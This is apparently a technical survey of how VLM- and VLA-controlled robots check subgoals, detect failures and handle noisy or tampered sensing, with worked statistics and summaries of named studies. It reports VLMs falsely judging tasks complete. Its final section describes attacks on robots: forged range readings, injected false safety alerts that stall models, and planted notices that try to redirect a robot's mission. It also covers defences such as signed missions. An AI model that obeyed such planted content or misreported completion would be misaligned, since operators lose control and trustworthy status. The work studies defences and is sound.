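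POT-VLA gives each subgoal one of five verdicts. If the subgoal is "in progress", the VLA produces more movements, and if it is "done", the robot moves on. "Blocked" means that a precondition doesn't hold, and "failed" means that the robot ran out of time, broke a safety limit or can't carry out the step. If the verdict is "uncertain", because objects are out of view or have unstable or low-confidence readings, the robot looks again or identifies the objects again. The software also reports what went wrong, for example that the robot didn't grasp the object or that it put the object outside the goal region.

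| Verdict | KnowLoop | MPVI | POT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Next step | Motion planner takes over | Next subgoal |
| Not done | Restart the plan | Continue until the time limit, then move on | Continue, retry or make a new plan |
| Cannot tell | Ask a person | No such verdict | Look again or identify the objects afresh |

POT-VLA succeeded in 71 of 80 real-world trials, compared with 39 of 80 for the same VLA without the object records and checks. POT-VLA uses the object records both for the checks and as input to the VLA, so Ren and colleagues tested the two uses separately on four of the harder tasks.

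| VLA receives object records | Geometric checks and recovery | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15 of 40 |
| No | Yes | 22 of 40 |
| Yes | No | 31 of 40 |
| Yes | Yes | 34 of 40 |

Better information before the movement helped more than checking afterwards. The checks added seven successes without the object records and three with them. Each version had 40 trials, so chance could explain either gain.

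Another limitation of the trials is that one counted as a success only if the final geometric tests held. If the camera's calibration were off by a few centimetres, the software could approve a ball beside the basket, and the published score could include the same mistake. The VLA and the checker also use the same object records. Ren and colleagues chose this so that the robot doesn't act on one version of the scene and check another, but a constant position error then affects both the movement and its check.

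### Reading failure from inside a VLA

SAFE detects failures from a VLA's internal activations instead of asking about the scene. While the VLA computes a movement, its last layer holds a vector that summarises the images, the instruction and the robot's state. These vectors differ between successful and failed runs, and some of the difference carries over from one task to another. A small network learns to turn them into a failure score. It trains on complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

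In one version, the score adds up over time:

s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), for τ from 1 to t

Here e_τ is the list of internal numbers at step τ, g is the small network, and σ is the sigmoid function, so each step adds between 0 and 1. If a run adds 0.1 per step for 100 steps and then 0.8 per step for 20 steps after the robot drops a pot, its score is 26. A normal run that adds 0.1 per step has a score of 12 after the same 120 steps.

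Because the score keeps rising, a single fixed limit would be too loose early in a run or too strict later. SAFE uses a form of conformal prediction to set a limit that changes over time:

δ_t = μ_t + h_t

The first term is the average score of successful runs at step t, and h_t is a margin. In a simplified version with the same margin at every step, an engineer would take 19 other successful runs and find the largest amount by which each run's score exceeds the average. The 18th smallest of these values is the margin for a 10% false alarm rate. If the margin is 6, the limit at step 120 is 12 + 6, or 18, so the score of 26 raises the alarm.

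The guarantee is that a new successful run has at most a 10% chance of causing an alarm at any point during the run, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration runs. There is no guarantee about what share of failures the detector will catch. The experiments also apply a limit calibrated on familiar tasks to new ones, where even the guaranteed false alarm rate may not hold.

In the LIBERO simulator, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A failure detector that only counted steps would therefore look perfect in an evaluation. *SAFE* avoids this problem by comparing all runs of a task at the same step, set by the length of the shortest run.

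On unfamiliar LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE reached an AUROC of 0.73, while the best score based on token probabilities reached 0.54, close to guessing. SAFE's two versions averaged 0.77 and 0.78 across four combinations of model and simulator. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step, and its alarms followed missed grasps, failed insertions, objects slipping from the gripper and frozen arms. Results were much weaker on a real arm, where the researchers recorded 60 runs of each of 13 tasks and no method exceeded 0.64 on tasks it hadn't trained on. They suggest that the real failures were more varied than the simulated ones.

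### Judging a movement before the robot makes it

SAFE raises an alarm when a run is going badly, but the pot may already have fallen by then. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each short series of actions before the robot carries it out. A network receives the instruction, the camera image, the robot's state and the next five proposed actions, and estimates the probability that the actions are valid. If the probability is below 0.275, the VLA proposes another series. After five rejections, the robot carries out the proposal with the best predicted outcome, so the checker never stops the robot.

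The "valid" and "invalid" labels come from a critic, a separate network trained to estimate how promising a situation is. Roughly, a series of actions is labeled invalid if it leaves the task in a clearly worse position than the critic predicted, with an extra penalty if the run fails soon afterwards. The test results therefore measure agreement with the critic, which can be wrong.

On a test set of 100,459 action series, Pre-VLA accepted 2.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. Still, 28% of the series it rejected were valid, because valid ones were far more common. The published rates imply that about 11% of the test set was invalid, although the paper reports 20%. In the original data, only about 5% was invalid, and at that share the same error rates would make nearly half of all rejections wrong.

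The results on complete runs were less clear-cut. Sun and colleagues applied the checker to 60 successful and 60 failed runs. It approved an average of 84% of the action series in the successful runs and 52% in the failed ones. The 16% it rejected in successful runs is well above the 4.9% on the test set, although some of those series may have been poor movements from which the robot recovered.

In 10,000 simulated runs on each of four sets of tasks, Pre-VLA raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Picking at random from several proposals gave about the same success rate as the original VLA, so the gain came from the checker's choices. The time per step rose from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds, mostly because the VLA had to generate more proposals. On one set of tasks, the original VLA succeeded in 1.1% of runs, and Pre-VLA raised this to 4.0%. The tests used no real robots, so the results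 don't show whether the checker can prevent real collisions.

### What each kind of check misses

An action monitor can respond to a problem while the scene still looks normal. If the arm freezes halfway to the fridge, a check for milk on the shelf keeps correctly returning "no" and can't distinguish a stuck robot from a slow one. SAFE can raise an alarm well before a time limit would, and Pre-VLA can reject a bad reach before it changes the scene. Neither needs a list of facts to test, so they may also catch problems the engineer didn't anticipate.

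A scene check is better than a monitor at catching a mistake that the robot carries out smoothly. If the robot puts orange juice on the shelf instead of milk, its movements may look like those of a successful run. A monitor could learn to detect this from failed runs with the wrong object, but asking whether the milk is on the shelf checks for it directly. A scene check can also find that someone took the carton away after the robot let go, when there is no unusual movement for a monitor to detect.

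Subgoal checks and monitors can both miss side effects. Suppose the robot puts the milk on the top shelf but knocks over a jar on the way. The milk is where it should be, so the subgoal passes unless the check also covers the jar. A monitor may detect the collision if it disturbs the arm or resembles failures in the monitor's training data, but a light bump at the edge of the camera's view might do neither.

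SAFE's alarm is a single number, while POT-VLA's report that the robot didn't grasp the object suggests a specific repair. An engineer could use the monitor's alarm to trigger a scene check, as MPVI does with the gripper. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail, and the monitor catches 14 of them but also raises false alarms in 8 of the 80 successful runs. Stopping at every alarm would interrupt those 8 runs, whereas a quick scene check could let most of them continue. The 6 failures without an alarm would still need a check at the end of the action.

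## How noisy observations make the checks fail

A checker that wrongly rejects one sound subgoal in twenty will still interrupt most long plans, even when nobody is interfering with the sensors. A robot that repeats a check until it passes can lose much of the check's protection. Both effects are easy to calculate when errors are independent. Repeating the check may not help at all if many errors share a cause.

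### False rejections add up

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound subgoals. If its errors are independent, the chance that a plan with n sound steps meets at least one false rejection is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a checker wrongly denies a satisfied precondition 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a 20-step plan with one precondition per step has a 64% chance of at least one false denial, the same as for 20 comparisons with the chi-square gate. With three preconditions per step, the plan involves 60 checks and the chance rises to 95%. Keeping the chance at 10% over 20 checks would require an error rate of about 0.5% per check.

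If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of steps, a 20-step plan will have one false rejection on average, whether or not the errors are independent. But if the errors share a cause, such as sunlight shining into the camera, they could all occur in 5% of the plans, and the checker would then reject every step of those plans. Testing single steps can't show whether errors cluster this way, so engineers also need to test whole plans.

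One remedy is to repeat the check after a rejection and stop only if the second check also rejects the step. If errors are independent, false rejections fall from 5% to 0.25% per step, and the chance of at least one in 20 steps falls from 64% to 5%. This adds few checks because only rejected steps are checked again. However, a bad subgoal also gets a second chance to pass, so if a single check misses 10% of bad subgoals, this rule misses 19%.

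### Why most alarms can be false

When bad subgoals are rare, even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 subgoals are bad, and the checker catches 90% of the bad ones but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. It rejects 45 bad subgoals and 95 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 rejections, or 32%, are right. In general,

share of rejections that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

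where b is the share of bad subgoals, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

| Bad subgoals | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

A benchmark in which half the subgoals are bad can make a checker's alarms look far more reliable than they will be in a home.

The checker is still useful. It accepts 860 subgoals, of which only five are bad, so the share of bad steps that the robot carries out falls from 5% to 0.6%. By the cost-based threshold, stopping at these alarms is worthwhile if carrying out a bad step does more than about twice as much harm as stopping needlessly. The larger risk is that the planner records every rejection as an obstacle in the scene. It would then plan around 95 false obstacles for every 45 real ones.

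A second check with a different sensor can filter out false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms about 40 of the 45 correct rejections and 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 81% of the remaining rejections are right. This takes only 140 extra checks per 1,000 subgoals, but about ten bad subgoals now get through instead of five.

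### Retrying until something passes

When the checker rejects a subgoal, the planner usually proposes another. If each bad proposal has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in k independent tries is

1 − 0.90ᵏ

If a check wrongly accepts 10% of bad subgoals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 27% after three bad proposals and 65% after ten. The problem is worst when the task is impossible, because every proposal is then bad. For example, a robot told to load a dishwasher in a kitchen without one has no sound subgoal to find, so without a limit on retries, a bad subgoal will eventually pass.

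Retries help sound subgoals pass: with a false rejection rate of 5%, a sound subgoal fails three independent checks only once in 8,000 times. The checker can keep some of this benefit and accept fewer bad subgoals by taking three readings and going with the majority. It then accepts 2.8% of bad subgoals and rejects 0.7% of sound ones, but every step needs at least two readings.

These figures no longer apply if nothing changes between tries. Asking a VLM with fixed settings the same question about the same image won't change its rejection of a subgoal, whether the subgoal is bad or sound. The robot should retry only when it has a new observation or a different subgoal. As with repeated looks, it should also combine the new reading with the earlier ones.

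### Ten frames of the same shelf

Suppose the camera records ten frames of the partly hidden top shelf, and the VLM gives "clear" a probability of 0.60 each time. If the software starts from even odds and treats the frames as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.60/0.40) for each frame. After ten frames the odds are about 58 to 1, a probability of 0.98, which would pass a threshold of 0.90. But the frames are nearly identical, and the same bag hides the back of the shelf in all of them, so the probability should stay close to 0.60.

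A common approximation shows how much such readings are worth. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, then n readings provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, ten frames are worth about 1.1 independent frames and the combined probability is 0.61. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of frames is worth no more than two, which would give 0.69.

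Engineers can measure shared errors by running two checks on scenes where they know which subgoals are bad. Suppose each check misses 10% of bad subgoals. If the errors were independent, both checks would miss the same bad subgoal 1% of the time. If both miss it 6% of the time, the second check catches only four of every ten bad subgoals that the first misses, instead of nine.

### When the planner and checker share a model

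A checker can do well in tests and still miss the planner's mistakes. Suppose engineers write bad subgoals for a test, such as putting milk on a visibly full shelf, and the checker catches 90% of them. In use, the planner proposes 50 bad subgoals because its VLM has misread the image. If the checker uses the same VLM and repeats the misreading in 40 of those cases, it catches at most 10 of the 50, or 20%. The test didn't include bad subgoals caused by misread images. Engineers should also test the checker on mistakes the planner has made.

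*VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that relies on one VLM for planning, checking and recovery. While a VLA moves the arm, the VLM receives a new image every five seconds and decides whether to continue, go on to the next subgoal or stop and recover. After a stop, the same VLM reviews a fuller record of the task and can resume the movement if the alarm was false. The extra information may correct a mistake in the first check. But if the VLM consistently mistakes an orange for a lemon, the same error can affect the plan, the check and the recovery.

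Using a different VLM for the check may help, but two models trained on similar photographs can make the same mistakes, so a touch sensor is usually a better second source.

### "Not seen" is not "not there"

Classical planners usually make a closed-world assumption, meaning they treat a fact as false unless it is listed as true. If the detector doesn't list a jar on the top shelf, the planner proceeds as if no jar were there. ViPlan's planner also makes this assumption, but in the household tasks Merler and colleagues used the simulator to fill in facts that were out of view. A robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have that information.

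When a robot fails to detect an object, the less of the area it could see, the weaker the evidence that the object is absent. Suppose a jar is equally likely to be on the shelf or not, and the detector never reports a jar that isn't there. If the detector finds 90% of jars when the whole shelf is in view, then a report of no jar raises the probability that the jar is absent from 0.5 to 0.91. If a bag hides most of the shelf and the detector finds only 30% of jars, the same report raises the probability to only 0.59. The detector's output is identical in both cases, so the software also needs to record which parts of the shelf were visible.

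Confusing "not seen" with "absent" can also cause false rejections. If the subgoal is to pick up the milk and the carton is behind a bag, the checker may report that there is no milk and block a sound step. Recording the milk's presence as "unknown" avoids both errors, but the robot then has to spend time looking. It can reduce that time by checking only the unknown facts that the next subgoal depends on.

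### Old readings and unfamiliar rooms

A correct reading can become wrong while the robot is doing something else. Suppose people move things on the shelf once every 30 minutes on average, at random times. The chance that someone has done so within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/30)

which is 15% after five minutes and 63% after half an hour. If every such visit left something on the shelf, a "clear" reading with a probability of 0.95 would be worth only 0.80 after five minutes. The software should therefore store the time of each reading and give it an expiry time that suits the fact. The position of a wall can stay valid for months, but the contents of a gripper can change in a second.

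The time a model takes to answer adds to the delay. Chen and colleagues report that each call to a VLM in the cloud takes about one to five seconds. If a carton falls just after the camera takes an image, the robot may need up to ten seconds to respond, with five spent waiting for the next image and five for the answer. They suggest adding fast monitors that run on the robot. A gripper sensor can detect a dropped object with little computation, but it can't detect a jar falling over elsewhere.

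A change of lighting or room can affect many readings at once. If answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 are right 95% of the time in daylight but only 80% of the time in the evening, then with the same threshold, the share of accepted facts that are false rises from 5% to 20%. Azran and Keren advise engineers to test calibration in the setting where the robot will work. They also recommend treating θ, the probability that a belief set has to reach, as an adjustable risk budget rather than a guarantee that the plan will succeed.

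A robot can look for such a change by verifying some of the facts it has accepted. At an error rate of 5%, it should find about two errors in 40 facts. Eight or more would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so finding that many would give the robot good reason to stop relying on the old calibration. Verification takes time and requires better evidence than that from the camera that may be at fault.

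A large belief set can also be a warning sign, because vague readings make more states plausible. At θ = 0.90, a typical set in Azran and Keren's grocery task had 22 states with GPT-4.1 and about 1,750 with Qwen3-VL-32B. But a small set doesn't prove that perception is good. In the blocks world, Gemma 4 E2B's sets typically had only eight states, and their coverage was 44%.

### Dead ends and endless repetition

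Merler and colleagues inspected several failed ViPlan runs by hand. In one run, the robot had to move an orange block from the top of its column. The VLM answered that the block wasn't on top, so the symbolic planner ruled out the move. No other sequence of moves led to the goal, and the run ended.

In another task, the opposite error led the planner to repeat an impossible step. The task required two windows to be open, and one already was. The VLM described that window's panes as aligned with the frame, with no gap, and so classified it as closed. The planner then instructed the robot to open it, and the simulator rejected the action. The planner can keep choosing this step as long as the VLM gives the same answer. In ViPlan a rejected action leaves the scene unchanged, but a real robot arm could damage an open window by pulling on it.

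Telling the VLM about failures did little to improve success. In one version of the system, the prompt included the failed action, the VLM's earlier answers, and whether the precondition check or the simulator had caught the problem. Average success stayed at 47% in Blocksworld and rose only from 4% to 5% in the household tasks. Direct planners also got stuck, either repeating a refused action or alternating between two refused actions after misdiagnosing the cause.

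Counting the failed action as evidence outside the VLM may work better. Suppose the VLM gives a probability of 0.10 that the window is open. An "open" command fails 95% of the time if the window is already open and 5% of the time if it is closed. One failure then multiplies the odds that the window is open by 19 and raises the probability to 0.68, which is enough to make the robot look again instead of pulling harder. A second failure should count for less, because a stuck handle could explain both.

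The software can also detect loops directly by recording each subgoal with the scene facts that led to it. If the same combination recurs without new evidence, the robot should try something else. This check takes almost no computation, but it can miss a loop in which the VLM's answers keep changing slightly. A limit on the total number of attempts stops those loops too.

### False and missed completions

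*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar et al., 2026) tests which error in completion checks does more damage, a false report of success or a missed success. In the simulated system, a VLM gives short commands to a VLA that controls a two-armed robot. A success detector, also a VLM, decides when the robot has completed a command and should get the next one. The researchers gave the detector contact data from the simulator to make it as accurate as possible, then corrupted its answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, testing each type of error separately.

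At a 10% error rate, performance rose slightly. At higher rates, false reports of success lowered performance drastically, probably because they made the VLM issue a new command before the robot had finished the last one. Missed successes had only a moderate effect. The system may have tolerated the 10% rate because the VLM checks the scene again before each command and can repeat an unfinished step. A robot that drives to another room after a false report of success has less chance to recover.

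The study probably underestimates the harm from missed successes. Its errors were independent, so even at a 50% error rate, the detector would miss a success five times in a row only 3% of the time. Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector is likely to repeat its mistakes. If the robot's arm hides the result, every check may miss the success until the arm moves. Repeated false successes could also be worse than independent ones, because later checks would be less likely to correct the first mistake.

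Chen and colleagues counted both kinds of error for four VLMs, using the simulator's record of what happened. The table gives totals for 90 runs per model on tasks that required common sense.

| VLM | False completions | Missed completions | Moved on too early | Failed tasks judged successful at the end | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 35 | 23 | 4 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 23 | 68 | 27 | 42.2% |
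| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 21 | 61 | 33 | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 136 | 41 | 146 | 36 | 33.3% |

These completion errors made up 67% to 82% of each model's recorded VLM errors, far more than planning errors did. Most of the counts can't be converted into error rates without the number of checks each model made. The numbers of false completions and early moves to the next subgoal are nearly equal, which suggests that many mistakes were counted as both.

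If each run had one final check and the success rates come from the same runs, the final judgements suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly approved about 10% of its failed tasks, and the other three models roughly 52% to 67%. A robot that learned from these judgements could store many failures as successes.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success and the fewest false completions, although it missed more real completions than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the finding that false completions do more damage but doesn't prove it, because Claude Opus 4.6 was also much better at detecting other failures.

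### What the remedies cost

The main drawback of looking again from a new viewpoint is the time it takes. If each look takes ten seconds, looking again after the 140 rejections in the earlier example adds 23 minutes per 1,000 subgoals. Looking again before every subgoal would add nearly three hours. In Azran and Keren's test with hidden objects, revealing one feature fixed 9 of the 32 failed plans that were based on the most likely state. The revealed information was always correct, so a real look might help less, although the robot could choose a more useful place to look. A new viewpoint also helps little when the whole room is dark.

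A different sensor can supply evidence that the camera lacks. Hu and colleagues tested their VLM planner on long tasks with several kinds of information about the scene. It succeeded on 38.8% of tasks with images alone and 35.7% with an added text description of those images. Basing the description on data about which objects were touching raised success to 52.4%. The contact data came from the simulator, so real touch sensors would probably help less. Boxes that a VLM drew around the objects also raised success to 47.9%, so further processing of the same image can sometimes help.

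The extra sensor has to be bought, calibrated and maintained, and it makes errors of its own. If either of two sensors can block a subgoal, and each independently rejects 5% of valid subgoals, together they reject 9.75%.

Time windows use fewer resources, but they slow the robot down. Requiring three "done" readings in a row would reduce a 10% rate of false completions to 0.1% if the errors were independent. With five seconds between checks, this adds at least ten seconds to each subgoal, or more than three minutes to a 20-step plan. The extra readings don't help if the VLM makes the same mistake every time.

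A timer can keep a missed completion from holding up the robot indefinitely. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the robot succeeded in 52.4% of long tasks when control returned to the VLM every eight seconds, compared with 57.4% with the success detector. The timer is still a good backup because it returns control even if the detector misses a completed step. Hu and colleagues recommend an interval of four to eight seconds, because shorter intervals require more VLM queries and longer ones can use up the time allowed for the task.

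A limit on retries takes almost no computation, and if errors are independent, it rarely makes the robot abandon a sound subgoal. But if a persistent misreading caused the rejection, the robot will abandon the subgoal every time. It therefore needs a fallback, such as using another sensor, choosing another route to the goal or asking a person.

Asking a person is usually the most disruptive option. If the robot asked about every rejection in the earlier example, it would interrupt someone 140 times per 1,000 subgoals, 95 of them needlessly. Filtering the rejections through an independent second check would reduce this to about 50, ten of them needless. Too many false alarms may also lead people to approve steps without looking. Even a careful person can't help much if they see only the robot's own picture of a bag in front of the shelf.

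The robot must also be able to wait safely for an answer. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed arm can stop, but a humanoid may have to keep moving to stay balanced.

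## When someone tampers with what the robot senses

Someone who interferes with a robot's sensors can choose which fact to falsify and when, and so can aim for the most damaging mistake. Glare can also make a robot misread a shelf, but only by accident. Liu and colleagues call it a safety failure when a robot misperceives an obstacle through natural causes and a security failure when someone causes the same error on purpose, although the collision may be identical.

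Confidence scores offer little protection against an error that an attacker has chosen. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary images can be wrong about falsified ones every time while reporting 0.97 confidence, so the score gives the robot no signal to check again. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat attacks on the consistency between modalities as a separate class. They also note that robots rarely pass uncertainty explicitly from perception to planning and control, so even a low score may not slow the robot down.

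### Why agreement proves less

An attacker who controls several sources can also make them agree. Suppose two sensors each report correctly 95% of the time, whether the top shelf is clear or blocked, and their errors are independent. If both report "clear", the likelihood ratio is 19 × 19, or 361. Now add a 1% chance that someone controls both sensors and makes them report "clear" whatever is on the shelf. The ratio becomes

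(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95²) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 72

A third sensor that the same person controls would raise it only to 85, and adding more such sensors could never raise it above 1 / 0.01, or 100. A third sensor that the person can't tamper with would instead multiply the 72 by 19, giving about 1,400.

Accidental correlated errors also make a second sensor less useful as a check, but engineers can measure those errors in tests. They can't measure the 1% that way, because it depends on who wants to interfere and what they can reach. Touch and vision seldom fail for the same natural reason, but one intruder may be able to alter both if their readings travel over the same unprotected network. Whether the sensors remain independent under attack therefore depends on what they share, including networks, computers and software.

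### A controller that accepted false obstacles

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested whether a language model steering a wheeled robot would act on false range readings. Software turned the readings into a short description of whether each of eight directions around the robot was clear or blocked at close range. The model received this description as the robot's current state and chose whether to drive forward, turn or stop.

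The model acted on the false description in all 90 runs, 30 for each of three invented scenes. It turned when the description put an obstacle in front and stopped when every direction was blocked. It also stopped when seven directions were blocked but the way ahead was clear.

Dorzhiev concludes that the controller made no cross-modal or temporal checks before acting on the readings. The evidence is narrow because the test used one model, in software, with no live sensor feed, so the model never received a true reading that contradicted the false one. Turning and stopping were sensible responses to the first two descriptions. The result shows that this system had no check, but it doesn't show that a model would ignore a camera image of open floor.

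An attacker would need access to the robot's internal messages to falsify sensor readings, and anyone with that access could also send commands straight to the wheels. But false readings are harder to notice. To a monitor that checks only the commands, the robot would appear to be stopping for obstacles, and the log would contain obstacles that seem to justify each stop.

### Comparisons that could expose the false scene

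The table shows which comparisons could have helped if the robot had made them.

| Range readings compared with | Only the range readings are false | Every message on the network is false |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Exposed, if the camera covers the same directions | Not exposed |
| Earlier range readings | Exposed, if obstacles appear implausibly fast | Not exposed |
| Distance driven, from the wheels | Exposed, if obstacles don't get nearer or farther as they should | Not exposed |
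| Map built from the same range readings | Not exposed once the false readings are in the map | Not exposed |
| The command the model chose | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| A separately wired sensor covering the same area | Exposed | Exposed, if the attacker can't reach that sensor |

The second column of results assumes that the attacker makes the false messages consistent with one another. Software can't detect a contradiction if all its evidence supports the same false scene.

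A check that compares each reading only with the previous one can also miss a slow change. With the chi-square gate's earlier limit of 0.098 m, an object's reported position could shift by 0.02 m per reading without triggering an alarm and be 0.20 m off after ten readings.

A forged fact, like a missed detection, can get past a check on the plan. Liu and colleagues point out that if someone has forged an object's position, a planner can follow the user's instruction faithfully and still choose the wrong action. Of the 58 attack studies in their survey, 29 involved sensors or perception but only four involved the stored state of the scene, so researchers have tested forgery of that state much less.

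### False warnings that keep the robot from working

An attacker may want the robot to do nothing. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, gave four VLMs household tasks, along with generated pictures of rooms and transcripts of nearby speech. Some transcripts contained short false safety alerts. The models chose the next action, but no robot carried it out.

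The researchers compared a baseline prompt with six prompts that each added a defence. They counted full stops and all disruption, which also included needless calls to a person and replies that acknowledged the alert without continuing the task. The table gives both figures for the five most effective alerts, with full stops first.

| Model | Baseline | Told to check alerts against the camera | Told to distrust audio |
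|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% / 77% | 13% / 31% | 5% / 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% / 70% | 10% / 11% | 2% / 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% / 45% | 71% / 71% | 30% / 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% / 96% | 28% / 86% | 10% / 98% |

Checking against the camera reduced full stops for three models but increased them for InternVL3.5, so telling a model to cross-check evidently doesn't guarantee that it will do it well. Some alerts concern things a camera can't show, such as a fault inside a motor. A temperature sensor would be the right source for those.

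Steinberg and Gal conclude that the defences changed the form of the disruption instead of ending it. This best describes Qwen3-VL, which mostly stalled instead of stopping when told to distrust audio. It also stalled in many trials without a false alert, and the paper attributes only 31.5 percentage points of the 98% to the attack. For Gemini-3-Flash, the same instruction cut total disruption from 77% to 5%. But with that instruction, all four models responded to less than 7% of genuine hazards, so a robot using it would usually carry on after a real warning.

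Another prompt told the models to wait for three consistent alerts within five seconds. It cut GPT-5-Nano's disruption from 70% to 5%, but Qwen3-VL's only from 96% to 87%. A person may also shout a real warning only once, which wouldn't meet this rule. Counting alerts helps only if they come from separate sources, and the models didn't seem to take this into account. Two different false alerts stopped InternVL3.5 in 65.8% of trials, compared with 35.8% for the same alert given twice, although the two alerts came through the same audio channel. For Gemini-3-Flash, the rates were 77.5% and 75.0%. Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the models treated differing alerts as corroboration.

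### One objection or several

If a consistency checker blocks a subgoal whenever any source disagrees, an attacker can stop the robot by falsifying just one source. Each added source gives the attacker another possible target.

Suppose n sources report on a scene fact, and the checker blocks the subgoal if at least k of them object. Assume that sources the attacker doesn't control are always right. To block a sound subgoal, the attacker needs control of k sources. To get a bad one accepted, the attacker must leave fewer than k honest objections, which takes control of n − k + 1 sources. With three sources, the numbers are:

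| Objections that block a subgoal | Sources needed to block a sound subgoal | Sources needed to pass a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so changing k trades safety against availability. Adding a source that the attacker can't reach can improve both. Three sources with a majority rule are the smallest arrangement that withstands one falsified source in both directions. But few robots have three independent ways to examine the back of a shelf, and sensors also make mistakes when no one has tampered with them.

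Looking again after a conflict sets the robot back less than abandoning the subgoal, but an attacker can keep it looking by causing repeated conflicts. After a fixed number of looks, the robot could move on to work that doesn't depend on the disputed source. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting false stops, delays and lost task success as well as blocked attacks when testing defences, because a robot that always refuses to act would block every attack but be of little use.

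### Authenticated sources

ROS 2, the robot software framework in Dorzhiev's tests, can require programs to prove their identity before they send messages. Dorzhiev notes that this would have blocked the false range readings, but robots commonly run without it. This protection works only if the attacker has no valid key and engineers have set the system up correctly. Liu and colleagues cite work that found weaknesses in key storage and configuration even with ROS 2's security features on.

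Authentication shows where a reading came from, but not whether it is true. A genuine camera facing a misleading picture will send a correctly signed image of it. Authentication also has to happen before the language model receives the text. Steinberg and Gal tested one prompt that told the models to obey only a registered voice, but a transcript doesn't contain the voice. With that prompt, full stops averaged 57.8% across the four models, compared with 67.6% for the baseline.

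### Separating instructions from observed text

A consistency check can't help when the sensors are working and the misleading content is really there. If someone puts up a notice redirecting a delivery robot, two cameras will capture the same text. Liu and colleagues separate this case from corrupted signals because it needs a different defence. The robot has to determine whether a notice has the authority to change its task. If the notice reaches the planner as ordinary text, a model that gives text too much weight may be especially likely to follow it.

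*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that enforces this separation outside the language model. The operator approves and digitally signs a mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits and an expiry time. The software labels each piece of information with its source. Text from a camera can describe the scene but can't change the destination. The language model proposes actions, and an ordinary program compares each one with the signed mission. A separate safety gate checks for physical danger, and the robot acts only if the action passes both checks.

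The researchers exposed two planners to false instructions that tried to change the mission, for example by substituting another object or destination. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 11 unauthorised actions that passed the safety gate because they were designed to be physically harmless. AuthGuard-R blocked them and accepted all seven legitimate actions. With only seven legitimate actions tested, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as about 35%.

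In an early run, the system accepted an unwanted return to base because the signed mission didn't limit that action to times when the battery was low. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition.

AuthGuard-R also relies on a trusted estimate of the robot's state. If the robot is in Room 103 but its localisation software reports Room 101, the system can approve a delivery in the wrong room. A command such as "Put the milk on the top shelf" can be fully authorised even when a falsified image hides a jar, so the robot still needs a consistency checker. Chepuri and Srivastava haven't tested the system in a simulator or a ROS 2 control loop, so its effect on a moving robot is unknown.

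### A stop that needs no agreement

AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions when information is missing or one of its components fails. The design allows a small set of emergency actions to be authorised in advance so that the robot can still respond. These include stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. A pre-authorised stop doesn't depend on sensor data that someone may have falsified.

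A false alert is meant to make the robot stop, so it matters which channels can trigger a stop. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks and voice authentication outside the language model, although they tested neither. An emergency button could stop the robot immediately, while an unverified spoken warning could make it slow down and check the relevant sensor. The robot could also require stronger evidence to restart than to stop, but an attacker could then prolong each false stop. This defence also assumes that the robot can stop safely, which a humanoid that has to keep moving to balance cannot do.
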